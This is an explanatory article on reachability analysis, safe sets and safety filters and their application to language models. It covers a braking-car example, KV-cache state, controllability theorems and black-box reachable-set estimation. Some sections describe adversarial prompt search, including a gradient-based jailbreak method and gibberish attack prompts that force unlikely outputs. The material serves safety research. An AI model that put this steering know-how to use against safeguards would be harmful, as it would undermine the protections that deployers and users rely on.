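# Reachability and Safe Sets Applied to Generative AI Models

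## What are a reachable set, a safe set and a safety filter?

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. It computes which states a system can reach and, in safety work, from which states it can still avoid failure. Engineers use it to protect aircraft, cars and robots. A program checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would make later failure unavoidable. The mathematics goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s.

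Since about 2023, researchers have tried to apply the same method to generative AI, meaning language models, the agents built on them and other models that produce text, images or actions. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) makes the general argument that an AI system's output influences what its user does next, so harm in a conversation, like a crash on a road, may become unavoidable well before it happens. The guarantees that control theory can provide for such a system depend on the theory's assumptions, which are easiest to see in the kind of machine engineers developed it for.

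### State, dynamics and failure

A car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second.

The *state* of a system is the information that, with the inputs to come, determines what happens next (or the probabilities of what happens next). For the car two numbers will do, the distance to the wall and the speed. The colour of the paint is not part of the state. The wetness of the road would be, if it changed the braking. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the inputs. A controller, which may be a driver or a program, chooses the *control input*, here a braking rate between 0 and 5 m/s². Everything else that affects the next state goes into the *disturbance*: wind, worn brake pads, and the errors of the model itself. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review that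 brings the main safety methods into one framework, write the dynamics as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

where x is the state at step k, u the control input and d the disturbance. A rule for choosing u from x is a *policy*.

Somebody then has to specify what counts as harm. The *failure set* is the set of states that do, and for the car it contains every state in which the front bumper is past the face of the wall. A *margin function*, g(x), turns this yes-or-no matter into a number that is positive outside the failure set, negative inside it, and measures the distance to its edge. For the car, g is simply the distance left. (The model lets the car travel on through the wall, so that a margin of −5 means that it would have needed 5 metres more.)

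### Reachable tubes and safe sets

Stopping from speed v at braking rate a takes v²/2a metres, which is 400/10 = 40 metres for this car. At 50 metres from the wall, the car is safe because it can stop with 10 metres to spare. At 35 metres, it has not yet crashed, but a crash is already certain, and full braking only reduces the impact speed to about 7 m/s. An action can violate no constraint now but make a later violation unavoidable, which Bajcsy and Fisac regard as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

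The *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which failure at some time within a given horizon cannot be avoided. It is "backward" because the computation starts at the failure set and works back in time. The horizon matters. From 35 metres, under full braking, the car reaches the wall after about 2.6 seconds, so this state belongs to the three-second tube and not to the two-second one. A car that brakes fully from 20 m/s has stopped after four seconds, and at that speed a longer horizon adds nothing to the tube. (In work on reaching goals the same term covers the states from which a controller *can* get to a target. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use it that way.)

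With an unlimited horizon, the *safe set* is everything outside the tube, meaning the states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. For the car, these are the states where the distance is at least v²/10. Hsu and colleagues warn against confusing the safe set with the constraint set, which is everything outside the failure set. The car at 35 metres is outside the safe set, but a detector that only checks for collisions would not flag it because it is still in the constraint set.

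No computer can check an infinite future step by step, so the theory relies on *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. If a policy makes a set forward invariant and the set does not overlap the failure set, the system can stay safe forever from any state in it. Such sets are easy to find but often useless. For example, a robot that never moves will never drive into anything, but Hsu and colleagues remark that it may not satisfy some customers. Engineers therefore want the largest such set, which reachability analysis computes. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) points out that this set contains every other set that a controller can keep invariant outside the failure region.

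### The safety value function

Isaacs made the computation possible with a change of question. Whether a pursuer catches an evader is a matter of yes or no, which he called a game of kind. He replaced it with a game of degree, in which the pursuer tries to make the closest distance between the two as small as possible and the evader tries to make it as large as possible. Whoever plays the second game well also plays the first one well. Applied to safety, the trick gives the *safety value function*, the smallest margin that will ever occur from a state if the controller does its best:

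V(x) = max over policies of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of g(xₜ) ]

For the car the best policy is to brake fully at once.

| Seconds of full braking | Speed (m/s) | Distance left, from 50 m | Distance left, from 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | 15 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | −5 |

The value is the smallest number in each column, which is +10 from 50 metres and −5 from 35 metres. Its sign shows whether the state is safe, and its size shows how safe or unsafe the state is.

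Nobody has to list every policy to find V. The worst margin from now on is either the margin at this moment or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller. Without a disturbance, that gives the safety Bellman equation, here in the form that *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on robot safety, uses:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

A solver starts with V = g, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeats until V stops changing. The best action in any state is then the one that leads to the highest V. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, adds up rewards over time, so a long good period can make up for a brief bad one. This equation doesn't allow that, because it keeps only the lowest value of g over time.

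In continuous time a partial differential equation takes the place of the Bellman equation, and *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* has its name from it:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, g − V } = 0, where H = max over u of ∇V · f(x, u)

H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V by moving the state. The equation requires that, at every point, either the present margin is the worst there will be (V = g) or V stays constant along the best trajectory.

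### Playing against the disturbance

Suppose now that the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s² on a bad day, and that nobody knows in advance which day it is. Reachability analysis handles this by treating the disturbance as an opponent:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

This is the Isaacs equation. The order of "max" and "min" means that the disturbance is chosen after the control input and with knowledge of it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this advantage makes the resulting notion of safety conservative. Treating the disturbance as an opponent covers every possible case at once. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop, so the value at 50 metres drops from +10 to 0, leaving no margin. At 35 metres the value drops from −5 to −15.

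A *robust* safety guarantee holds for every disturbance within the assumed bound. A *probabilistic* guarantee means that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, under an assumed distribution of disturbances. Hsu and colleagues think this weaker guarantee is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but they are less comfortable with it for self-driving cars, because many of the events that matter most are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

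Robustness to a wider range of disturbances makes the safe set smaller. A robot that plans for the worst possible behavior from every pedestrian may not move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

### The safety filter

A *safety filter* applies a safe set while a system is running. It can be placed around any controller and consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between them. When the controller proposes an action, the monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterward. If so, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes another, usually the one the fallback policy would take.

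The filter accepts the proposed u if V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every allowed d, and otherwise takes the action with the highest worst-case V. Suppose the car with reliable brakes has a filter that checks once a second and a driver who never brakes. At 65 metres, another second of coasting leaves 45 metres, from which the car can still stop, so the filter does nothing. At 45 metres, another second would leave 25 metres, where the value is −15, so the filter overrides the driver and brakes fully. The car stops 5 metres short of the wall. A filter that checks ten times a second could wait until about 42 metres to override the driver.

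Control engineers call such a filter *least restrictive* because it overrides only actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that an engineer can design the filter without knowing anything about the task, and that it works with any controller, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. This is a large part of why AI researchers are interested in it. The controller can also be a person. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on some American fighter jets, monitors the pilot's flying and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

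The fallback does not have to be the best possible policy either. Hsu and colleagues prove that a system stays safe under any controller if it starts in a state from which the fallback works and the filter blocks every action after which the fallback would stop working. The filter may never use the fallback, but it has to keep it available. A poor fallback still keeps the system safe but gives the controller less freedom. If the car's emergency routine brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop, and the filter has to step in 40 metres earlier than necessary.

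This also allows filters without a value function. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepts the action only if the simulation ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still. If the model is uncertain, the simulation has to track the set of all states the disturbance could produce, called the forward-reachable set.

### Control barrier functions

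A least-restrictive filter intervenes late and all at once. A driver who keeps pressing on will feel the brakes slam on at the boundary, and a controller that repeatedly tries to leave the safe set can produce jerky, chattering motion along its edge. A *control barrier function* gives a smoother intervention. It is a function h(x), zero or above on a chosen safe set, whose value must not fall too fast near the edge. Formally, at every state in the set some control input must satisfy

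dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all, and the system cannot cross. The set is forward invariant as long as the controller respects the condition.

For the car, h can be the stopping margin, distance minus v²/10, and α(h) can be h itself, so the margin may shrink each second by no more than its current size. At 20 m/s and 60 metres, the margin is 20 metres, and coasting shrinks it by 20 metres per second, the most the condition allows. At 50 metres, still at 20 m/s, the margin is 10 metres and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 40 metres, the margin is zero and the car must brake at the full 5 m/s². Braking therefore builds gradually and starts 20 metres earlier than under the least-restrictive rule.

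If the control input enters the dynamics linearly, as it does here, the filter can quickly find the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a small quadratic program at every step. Finding a valid h is often hard, and Hsu and colleagues describe it as an open research problem for complicated systems. The set that h defines may also be smaller than the largest safe set. Wherever V is smooth enough, it is itself a valid barrier function for the largest safe set. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) connects the two approaches in another way, by adding a discount factor to a reachability game so that the barrier condition appears in the game's Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

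### From grids to neural networks

The standard solvers store V on a grid. At 100 points per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 grid points, while six variables require a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A drone modeled by its position, orientation and their rates of change has twelve, and the latent state of a language model, the vector of numbers that represents what it has processed so far, has thousands.

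Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. *DeepReach* (2020), by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and its boundary conditions. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), by Wang and Wu, applies the method to a multi-vehicle collision problem with nine state variables. DeepReach still needs an explicit model of the dynamics. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator or the real system, but it is poorly suited to the safety Bellman equation. Learning algorithms start from an arbitrary guess and improve it by applying the equation repeatedly, and this equation has wrong solutions as well as the right one. For example, if the margin g is never below −1000, a function equal to −1000 in every state satisfies the equation, because the minimum of g and −1000 is −1000.

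Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the obstacle with a time-discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read it as the probability that the episode continues after this step; with probability 1 − γ, the episode ends and only the present margin counts. With discounting, each application of the equation multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, a property called contraction. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting guess. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against known solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

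However, discounting can give V the wrong sign. In the car example with one-second steps and γ = 0.9, the doomed position at 35 metres gets a discounted value of about +2, because the comfortable margins of the first two seconds outweigh the crash. A filter that relied on the sign would let the car carry on. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −4.3, which has the correct sign. The discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, so practitioners raise γ during training. The comparison method in *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. El-Hajj and colleagues use a different discount, which multiplies the margin at each later time by a positive factor. This cannot change a margin's sign, so the sign of the value stays correct over a finite horizon. They prove that this version is also a contraction.

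ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, restores the opponent by training a safety controller against a second network, which is trained to produce disturbances that make the controller fail. This approximately solves the Isaacs equation. In one application, the trained policy kept a four-legged robot from falling while a person kicked it.

All these methods give up proof in order to scale. Hsu and colleagues state that filters which rely on a neural network's estimate of V have no guarantees, though they can be useful in practice. ISAACS recovers some assurance by treating its trained controller as an untrusted fallback and checking it at run time with forward-reachable sets, which makes the filter more cautious. Other researchers verify the network after training. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) addresses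 probabilistic assurances for DeepReach-style tubes. Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a formal proof for a learned value function, but for a double integrator, a system with a position and a speed that is about as complicated as the braking car. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, obtained formal proofs for nine standard control tasks.

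Chen and colleagues learned safety values for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They could check these values only against recorded runs, and they assumed that a robot that is safe at the end of a run stays safe afterwards. They acknowledge that this assumption can bias the labels.

### An error in the theorems

Exact solutions also depend on conditions, some of which specialists had overlooked until 2026. Deriving the safe set from the value function relies on the *level-set theorems*, according to which the disturbance can force a failure from exactly those states whose value is zero or less. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, showed that well-known versions of these theorems are false as stated. They traced one mistake to a 2005 paper that they call canonical and another to a 2015 paper.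 Claire Tomlin co-wrote both of those papers and the correction.

In their first counterexample, a point moves forward at constant speed towards an obstacle, which is a single point straight ahead. The controller can push sideways at any strength up to 1, while the disturbance must push left or right at exactly strength 1. The value of the starting state is exactly zero, so the 2005 theorem implies that the disturbance can force a collision. In fact it cannot. If the controller does not push at first, the disturbance must move the point off the line to the obstacle. By switching rapidly between left and right, it can still bring the point arbitrarily close to the obstacle. But once the point is off the line, the controller can push at full strength in the direction away from the line, and the point never returns to it. The theorem is missing a convexity condition, which requires that if the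 disturbance can produce two velocities, it can also produce every mixture of them.

The other counterexample concerns reaching a target instead of avoiding an obstacle. The disturbance may now push at any strength up to 1, and the target is a single point. The disturbance can react to the first instant of the controller's push and keep the point off the line forever. Yet the value is again zero, and a common form of the theorem wrongly counts the state as one from which the controller can reach the target. Targets have to be open sets (without their edge) and obstacles have to be closed sets (with their edge).

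In the obstacle case, the theorem errs on the side of caution by classifying as unsafe a state that the controller could keep safe. In the target case, it classifies a state as one from which the controller can guarantee success when the controller cannot. Both errors occur only where the value is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry immediately. The car at 50 metres with weak brakes is in such a state. Whether it is safe depends on whether touching the wall counts as a crash, and a sensible engineer would add a metre of margin. Still, the omission in the 2005 theorem went uncorrected for about two decades, although a system with two variables is enough to reveal it.

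### Five premises of a guarantee

A safety guarantee only gives conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection, sometimes raised, that such guarantees promise the impossible. In practice the conditions are hard to meet even for robots. Gurriet's *Applied Safety Critical Control* (2020) found a clear gap between analytical guarantees and real machines, whose safety margins usually come from experience and rules of thumb. For the methods above, the conditions amount to five premises.

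1. The state determines the future. If the road is wet and the state leaves that out, two cars with the same distance and speed have different futures, and no function of distance and speed can tell them apart. Where sensors do not reveal the whole state, the analysis has to use everything the controller has learned so far as its state, which makes the problem much harder. A filter also needs fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, points out.

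2. The dynamics are known, or their error is bounded. In a formal sense some model always fits, because one can let the disturbance choose the next state outright. But a disturbance with that much freedom can choose a failure state, and then no state is safe. A model helps only as far as it rules things out.

3. The failure set is correctly given. A filter that knows about the wall does nothing for a pedestrian standing in front of it. The mathematics takes the failure set as an input and contains no test of whether it is the right one.

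4. The controller has enough authority. Some available action must actually keep the system safe, and the system must start in a state where that is so. No filter can help a car that starts at 35 metres, and with no brakes at all the largest safe set contains no car that is moving towards the wall.

5. The disturbance stays within its assumed bound. A filter designed for brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s² will let a driver continue at 20 m/s until 50 metres from the wall. If the brakes then deliver 3, the car needs almost 67 metres to stop and hits the wall at 10 m/s, although the filter has worked exactly as designed.

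## How can a language model be treated as a dynamical system?

The braking car has a state of two numbers and dynamics that can be written on one line. A language model's developer knows its dynamics better than any engineer knows a car's, because they are a computer program that anyone with the model's files can run. The model's state is harder to deal with because it is very large and grows with every word.

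### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token on the list, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation is called *autoregressive* when each output becomes part of the next input.

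*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) works through one step with only three tokens. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which convert to probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. Before this conversion, the scores are divided by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 86%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

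A language model computes the scores from the text through a stack of *layers*. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and each layer revises that vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state*, which is what researchers usually mean by the latent state of a language model.

Tokens influence one another through *attention*. Each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's hidden state. To update the newest token, the layer compares a third vector, that token's query, with all the keys, then adds in a mixture of the values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new ones are added. Programs therefore store them in a *key-value cache*. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains,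 the model then computes keys and values only for the new token at each step, instead of recomputing them for the whole text.

### The exact state

Generation fits the form "next state = f(state, input)" if the state is the whole text and the input is the new token. The function f simply appends one to the other. The cache works equally well. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that for a cache X and a new token w

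Xₜ₊₁ = φ(Xₜ, w)

and that the scores for the following token also depend on Xₜ and w alone. The proof goes up through the layers. A new token adds one row to the table of hidden states, and because older tokens cannot attend to it, their rows stay as they were. The new row needs only the new token and the stored keys and values. The result is identical to what the model would compute by reading the entire text again. Krishnamurthy uses the same form and points out that the transition is deterministic. All the randomness is in which token the program draws.

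The dynamics of plain text generation are therefore known exactly, unlike those of a car. But the state is large. In the smallest GPT-2, each token adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to the cache, so a text that fills the model's window of 1,024 tokens has a cache of almost 19 million numbers. Current models have wider vectors and windows of around 100,000 tokens.

The window eventually stops the text from growing, because the program drops the oldest tokens when the text becomes too long. Pakniyat shows that the shortened text then forms a Markov chain with finitely many states. (A process is *Markov* if the probabilities of what happens next depend only on its present state.) Having finitely many states is not much help here, because GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible texts, whereas a solver for the car needed 10,000 grid points. Pakniyat also proves that greedy decoding must end in a repeating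 cycle, and offers this as the reason models sometimes get stuck in loops. But the proof only guarantees a repeat within about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ steps, so it can hardly explain why a model starts repeating itself after a page.

Some programs delete the oldest cache entries instead of shortening the text. The visible text is then no longer a state, because the model computed the remaining entries while the deleted tokens were still present, so those entries depend on them.

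An *agent*, a language model that can use tools such as a search engine or a file system, needs even more state. When the model writes a tool call, generation pauses until the program inserts the result into the text. Two agents with identical transcripts can each be about to delete a file when only one of the files has a backup. The cache does not contain the backup, so the state has to include the relevant part of the outside world. Pakniyat therefore uses separate clocks for layers, tokens and tool calls, and complains that control papers routinely conflate the first two. A claim that a model "reaches" something within five steps means little unless the reader knows whether the steps are layers, tokens or conversation turns.

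The exact state also does not come with a margin function. The car's state already included its distance to the wall. For text, Pakniyat notes that distances between token sequences or between their embeddings do not generally measure whether the model has made an error. There is no reason to expect them to measure harm any better, so somebody has to supply a separate evaluator.

### Smaller states

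Nobody can compute a value function over 19 million variables, so researchers use a smaller state. One option is a single hidden vector, usually that of the last token. BRT-Align, a method for monitoring generated text, models how this vector changes as the model writes. In work on long conversations, the state may be one *sentence embedding* per turn. A separate network computes this vector from a whole message, so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The designer of an agent can also define the state as a short summary of the agent and its environment, with details such as the money spent, the files changed and the permissions granted.

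Each of these summaries discards information. A summary is not enough to predict what happens next if it leaves out something that affects the outcome, just as the car's distance and speed are not enough when the road may be wet.

A single hidden vector looks like a poor candidate. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes one step of generation as

(cacheₜ, last vectorₜ) = f(cacheₜ₋₁, tokenₜ)

The last vector appears only on the left. It determines the probabilities of the next token, and the model doesn't use it again. The model computes the next vector from the new token and the cache. Suppose two conversations end in the same harmless sentence and have nearly the same last vector, but one contains a list of chemicals ten pages earlier. The conversations diverge as soon as a later token attends to that list, and it may have been impossible to predict this from their last vectors.

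The word "nearly" matters in that example because exactly identical vectors practically never occur. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different texts almost surely give different last-token vectors. For any two texts, the distance between their vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some parameter settings do separate the two texts, so the settings that give both the same vector form a set with no volume, and a random initialisation misses that set with probability one. Training by gradient descent does not lead into it either. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

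If the hidden vector identifies the text, it also determines the cache and the probabilities of everything that follows, so in theory a single hidden vector can serve as the state. But the theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can distinguish at most 2^65,536 texts, while a window of 100,000 tokens can hold more than 2^1,500,000 different texts. Some long texts must therefore share the same vector, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

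In practice, a learned model of the dynamics treats nearby hidden vectors as nearly the same situation, so it cannot use differences in the last decimals. Even the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues devised to recover a text from hidden states needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. If the state is a single hidden vector, part of the future will likely look random, and the analysis has to cover that part with an assumed disturbance.

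A sentence embedding loses more information. It usually leaves out earlier turns, and two messages that differ only by a "not" or one digit can have embeddings that are close together. The written summary discards the most information, but it can be the safest choice for a narrow failure set. For example, if failure means spending more than 500 dollars, the amount already spent and the price of the next purchase are enough to determine whether that purchase would cause a failure.

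### Who controls the inputs?

The car had one driver and one set of brakes. A language model has several inputs, and they belong to different people.

| Input | Who controls it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The company that deploys the model | Before the conversation |
| User's message | The user, who may be an attacker | Once per turn |
| Token choice | Whoever runs the generating program | At every token |
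| Change to hidden states | Whoever has access to the model's internals | In any layer, at any token |
| Tool results and retrieved documents | The outside world, including strangers | After a tool call |

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) also counts editing the model's parameters as a way of steering it. Such edits change the function f itself, so within one conversation they are part of the dynamics.

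The purpose of the analysis determines which of these is the control input and which is the disturbance. In a study of prompting, the user's message is the control input because the user is trying to achieve something, but a safety analysis has to treat the same message as a disturbance. The early control work on language models mostly treated the message as the control input. It studied *forward reachability*, meaning which outputs some input can produce, whereas a backward reachable tube starts from the failures.

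### Controllability over meanings

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues posted *Taming AI Bots* in May 2023, a few months after users had talked a popular chatbot into making disturbing remarks. They asked whether a person can bring such a bot into any "state of mind" by choosing suitable prompts, and believed they were the first to define the question formally.

Their state is the last C tokens of the conversation, where C is the length of the context window. Nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish, so they asked only whether a user can reach every meaningful sentence, and they defined meaningful sentences as those that can be put together from pieces of text on the internet. A *meaning* is a class of complete sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. They call a model *controllable* if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads to it almost certainly within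 a limited number of steps. Reachability is a much weaker property, because at a high enough temperature a model has some tiny probability of producing any sentence.

Soatto and colleagues proved a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a bot to be controllable. The necessary condition is that, with the most recent tokens held fixed, varying the older ones can produce every possible next token. The sufficient condition is that varying one particular earlier token, with all the others fixed, produces every possible next token exactly once. This second condition is demanding, because most single words in a long text hardly affect what follows. To apply the analysis to real chatbots, they postulated that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings in an effectively one-to-one way. They called this postulate the "most fragile element" of the analysis and said that it could not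 yet be tested. Their experiments instead tested whether language models can judge complete sentences as people do.

The paper established only what would follow if the postulate held, so it did not show that chatbots are controllable. The restriction to meaningful sentences is also a problem for safety, because attackers can type gibberish, and some of the most effective attacks of 2023 consisted of it.

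### The reachable output set

Later in 2023, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues dropped that restriction in *What's the Magic Word?* A state in their system can be any token sequence, of any length. At each step, the controller either adds a token or lets the model add one. They noted that this is unusual in control theory, where the state normally has a fixed size and the control input acts at the same time as the system's own dynamics.

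The *reachable output set* R(x₀) contains every output that some prompt can elicit, given a piece of text x₀ that the controller cannot change. Since long prompts are expensive, they also defined Rᵏ(x₀), the outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can elicit. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a collection of text-and-output pairs if

Pr[ y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

For example, if a model has k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a prompt of ten tokens or fewer can make it produce the desired output in at least 97% of cases.

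For a single attention layer they proved a limit on what a prompt can do. The layer's output is the sum of a part that comes from the fixed text and a part that comes from the prompt. If the fixed text's part points partly away from the desired output, the prompt has to cancel that component. Let b be the length of the component when there is no prompt. Then no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if

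b > k · γ

where γ depends on the fixed text, on the layer's weight matrices and on how long the prompt's vectors may be. Each prompt token can contribute only so much, and the limit grows in proportion to k. The theorem excludes outputs with certainty, which is rare in this field. But it covers one attention layer out of a whole network, and γ contains an exponential of the sizes of the weights and vectors, so that it may easily be too large to exclude anything of interest.

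The experiments instead studied the set by searching for prompts that work. Bhargava and colleagues used three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with greedy decoding and a single output token. The fixed texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles. For prompts of up to three tokens, they used their own search method. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used a gradient-based method that other researchers had developed to break chatbots' safety training.

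| Desired next token | Reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The one that actually follows in the article | Over 97%, all three models |
| One of the 75 that the model thinks most likely | At least 85%, all three models |
| Any token, drawn uniformly by likelihood rank | 46%, Falcon-7b |

The last row shows that a few of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search reached, the required prompt length was almost unrelated to how unlikely the token had been. A low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that an output is unreachable.

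All three figures are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only one token, and making a model write one odd word is far from making it write a page of instructions. Pakniyat also objects that the control input continues the text in the definition, whereas in the experiments the prompt comes before the fixed passage, which amounts to choosing a different starting state. The experimental setup is a sensible model of a company writing a system prompt, but not of a user joining a conversation already under way, whose input comes after the existing text.

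### Estimating reachable sets from outside

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of forward reachability so far, treats the model as a black box. Its method does not use weights, gradients or assumptions about the dynamics. The researchers send inputs to a model, measure the outputs, and calculate how many samples they need to support a conclusion.

Their system is a dialogue. An opening text x₀ starts it, the user supplies inputs u₀, u₁ and so on, and after each turn a *readout map* h converts the model's reply into a measurement y, for example its length or a score for how formal it is. They call the latest reply the state, although the function that produces the next reply takes all earlier replies and inputs as well, so that strictly speaking the state is the whole dialogue. This does no damage, because the method only ever runs complete dialogues.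 The reachable set after t turns is

R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ lead to yₜ = y }

A finite number of samples can't reveal this set exactly, and they relax it in two ways. They divide continuous measurements into N bins, so that a formality score between 0 and 1 falls into one of ten. And they ignore every bin that has a probability below some threshold p when the inputs come from a distribution that the experimenter has chosen. Their first theorem says that if the number of samples m satisfies

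m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

then with probability at least 1 − δ the samples have hit every bin that remains. The derivation is short. A bin with probability p or more escapes all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance that any of them escapes is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and one solves for the m that makes this equal to δ. With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, the answer is 104 samples. A check on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, confirmed the guarantee and suggested that about 40 would have been enough.

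To learn what a user can achieve from any starting point, they repeat this for many opening texts and keep only the outcomes found for all of them. This gives an estimate of the *α-controllable set*, the outcomes reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. A second theorem shows that keeping false inclusions below ε requires k ≥ log(εδ)/log(1 − α) openings, which is 57 when α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05. The reachable set for each opening can also be wrong, and these risks add up across openings, so the software uses stricter settings for the individual sets.

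Cheng and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that the estimate can never omit a member of the α-controllable set. Their own illustration has four openings and four sentence lengths, and each length is reachable from exactly three of the openings. With α = 0.25, all four lengths belong to the set. But the estimate keeps only lengths that turn up for all four openings, so it can be empty. An outcome may therefore be absent from the estimate because it failed to turn up for just one opening.

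### What the experiments found

In the main text experiment, three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had to write a story with a given degree of formality. After each reply, an automatic message reported the formality score and whether it was too high or too low. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, only Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did.

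The feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target, although a controller with feedback ought to converge. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write something 96.31% formal. Its first reply scored 99.72%, and after four corrections it repeated an earlier attempt, "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scores 99.64%.

Results on other tasks were hard to predict from these. Qwen3-4B fully controlled whether a number was odd or even, but Gemma3-4B, which did well on formality, did not. When the task was to write a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B 7%. Larger models did better, and within the Qwen family, coverage on formality rose steadily as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without examples, however, the largest Qwen model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average,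 compared with an expected 0.33 for random replies.

Image models had similar problems. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.5 objects. Most models tended to put an object in the centre regardless of the position requested. Two models produced images across the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

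That last result exposes a weakness in the concept, because coverage shows that every outcome occurs for some input, but not that anyone can tell which input to use. A program that ignored its input and chose "odd" or "even" at random would have full coverage of both. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, which is more informative for most practical purposes.

### Rare outcomes and attackers

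Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only for the input distribution, openings and readout they chose. In the formality experiment, the inputs were filled-in templates. The researchers had checked by hand that the requested formality values were reachable with *some* input, so "not controllable" in this experiment means not controllable with those templates.

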